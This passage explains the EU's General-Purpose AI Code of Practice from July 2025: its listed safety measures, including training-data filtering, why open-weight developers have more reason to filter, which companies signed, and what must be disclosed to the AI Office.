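The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure, alongside monitoring inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and releasing a model in stages. It illustrates filtering with data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, not with text about weapons.

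The code came out a few weeks before the three filtering projects of August 2025, too late to have caused them, and it doesn't require anyone to filter. Developers that sign it must use safeguards that suit how they release the model and withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. This is hard to do with refusals alone if the weights are public, so open-weight developers have a stronger reason to filter than developers of closed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

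Developers that sign must also describe their safety measures to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. European regulators may therefore learn which companies filter biology out of their training data without the public knowing.
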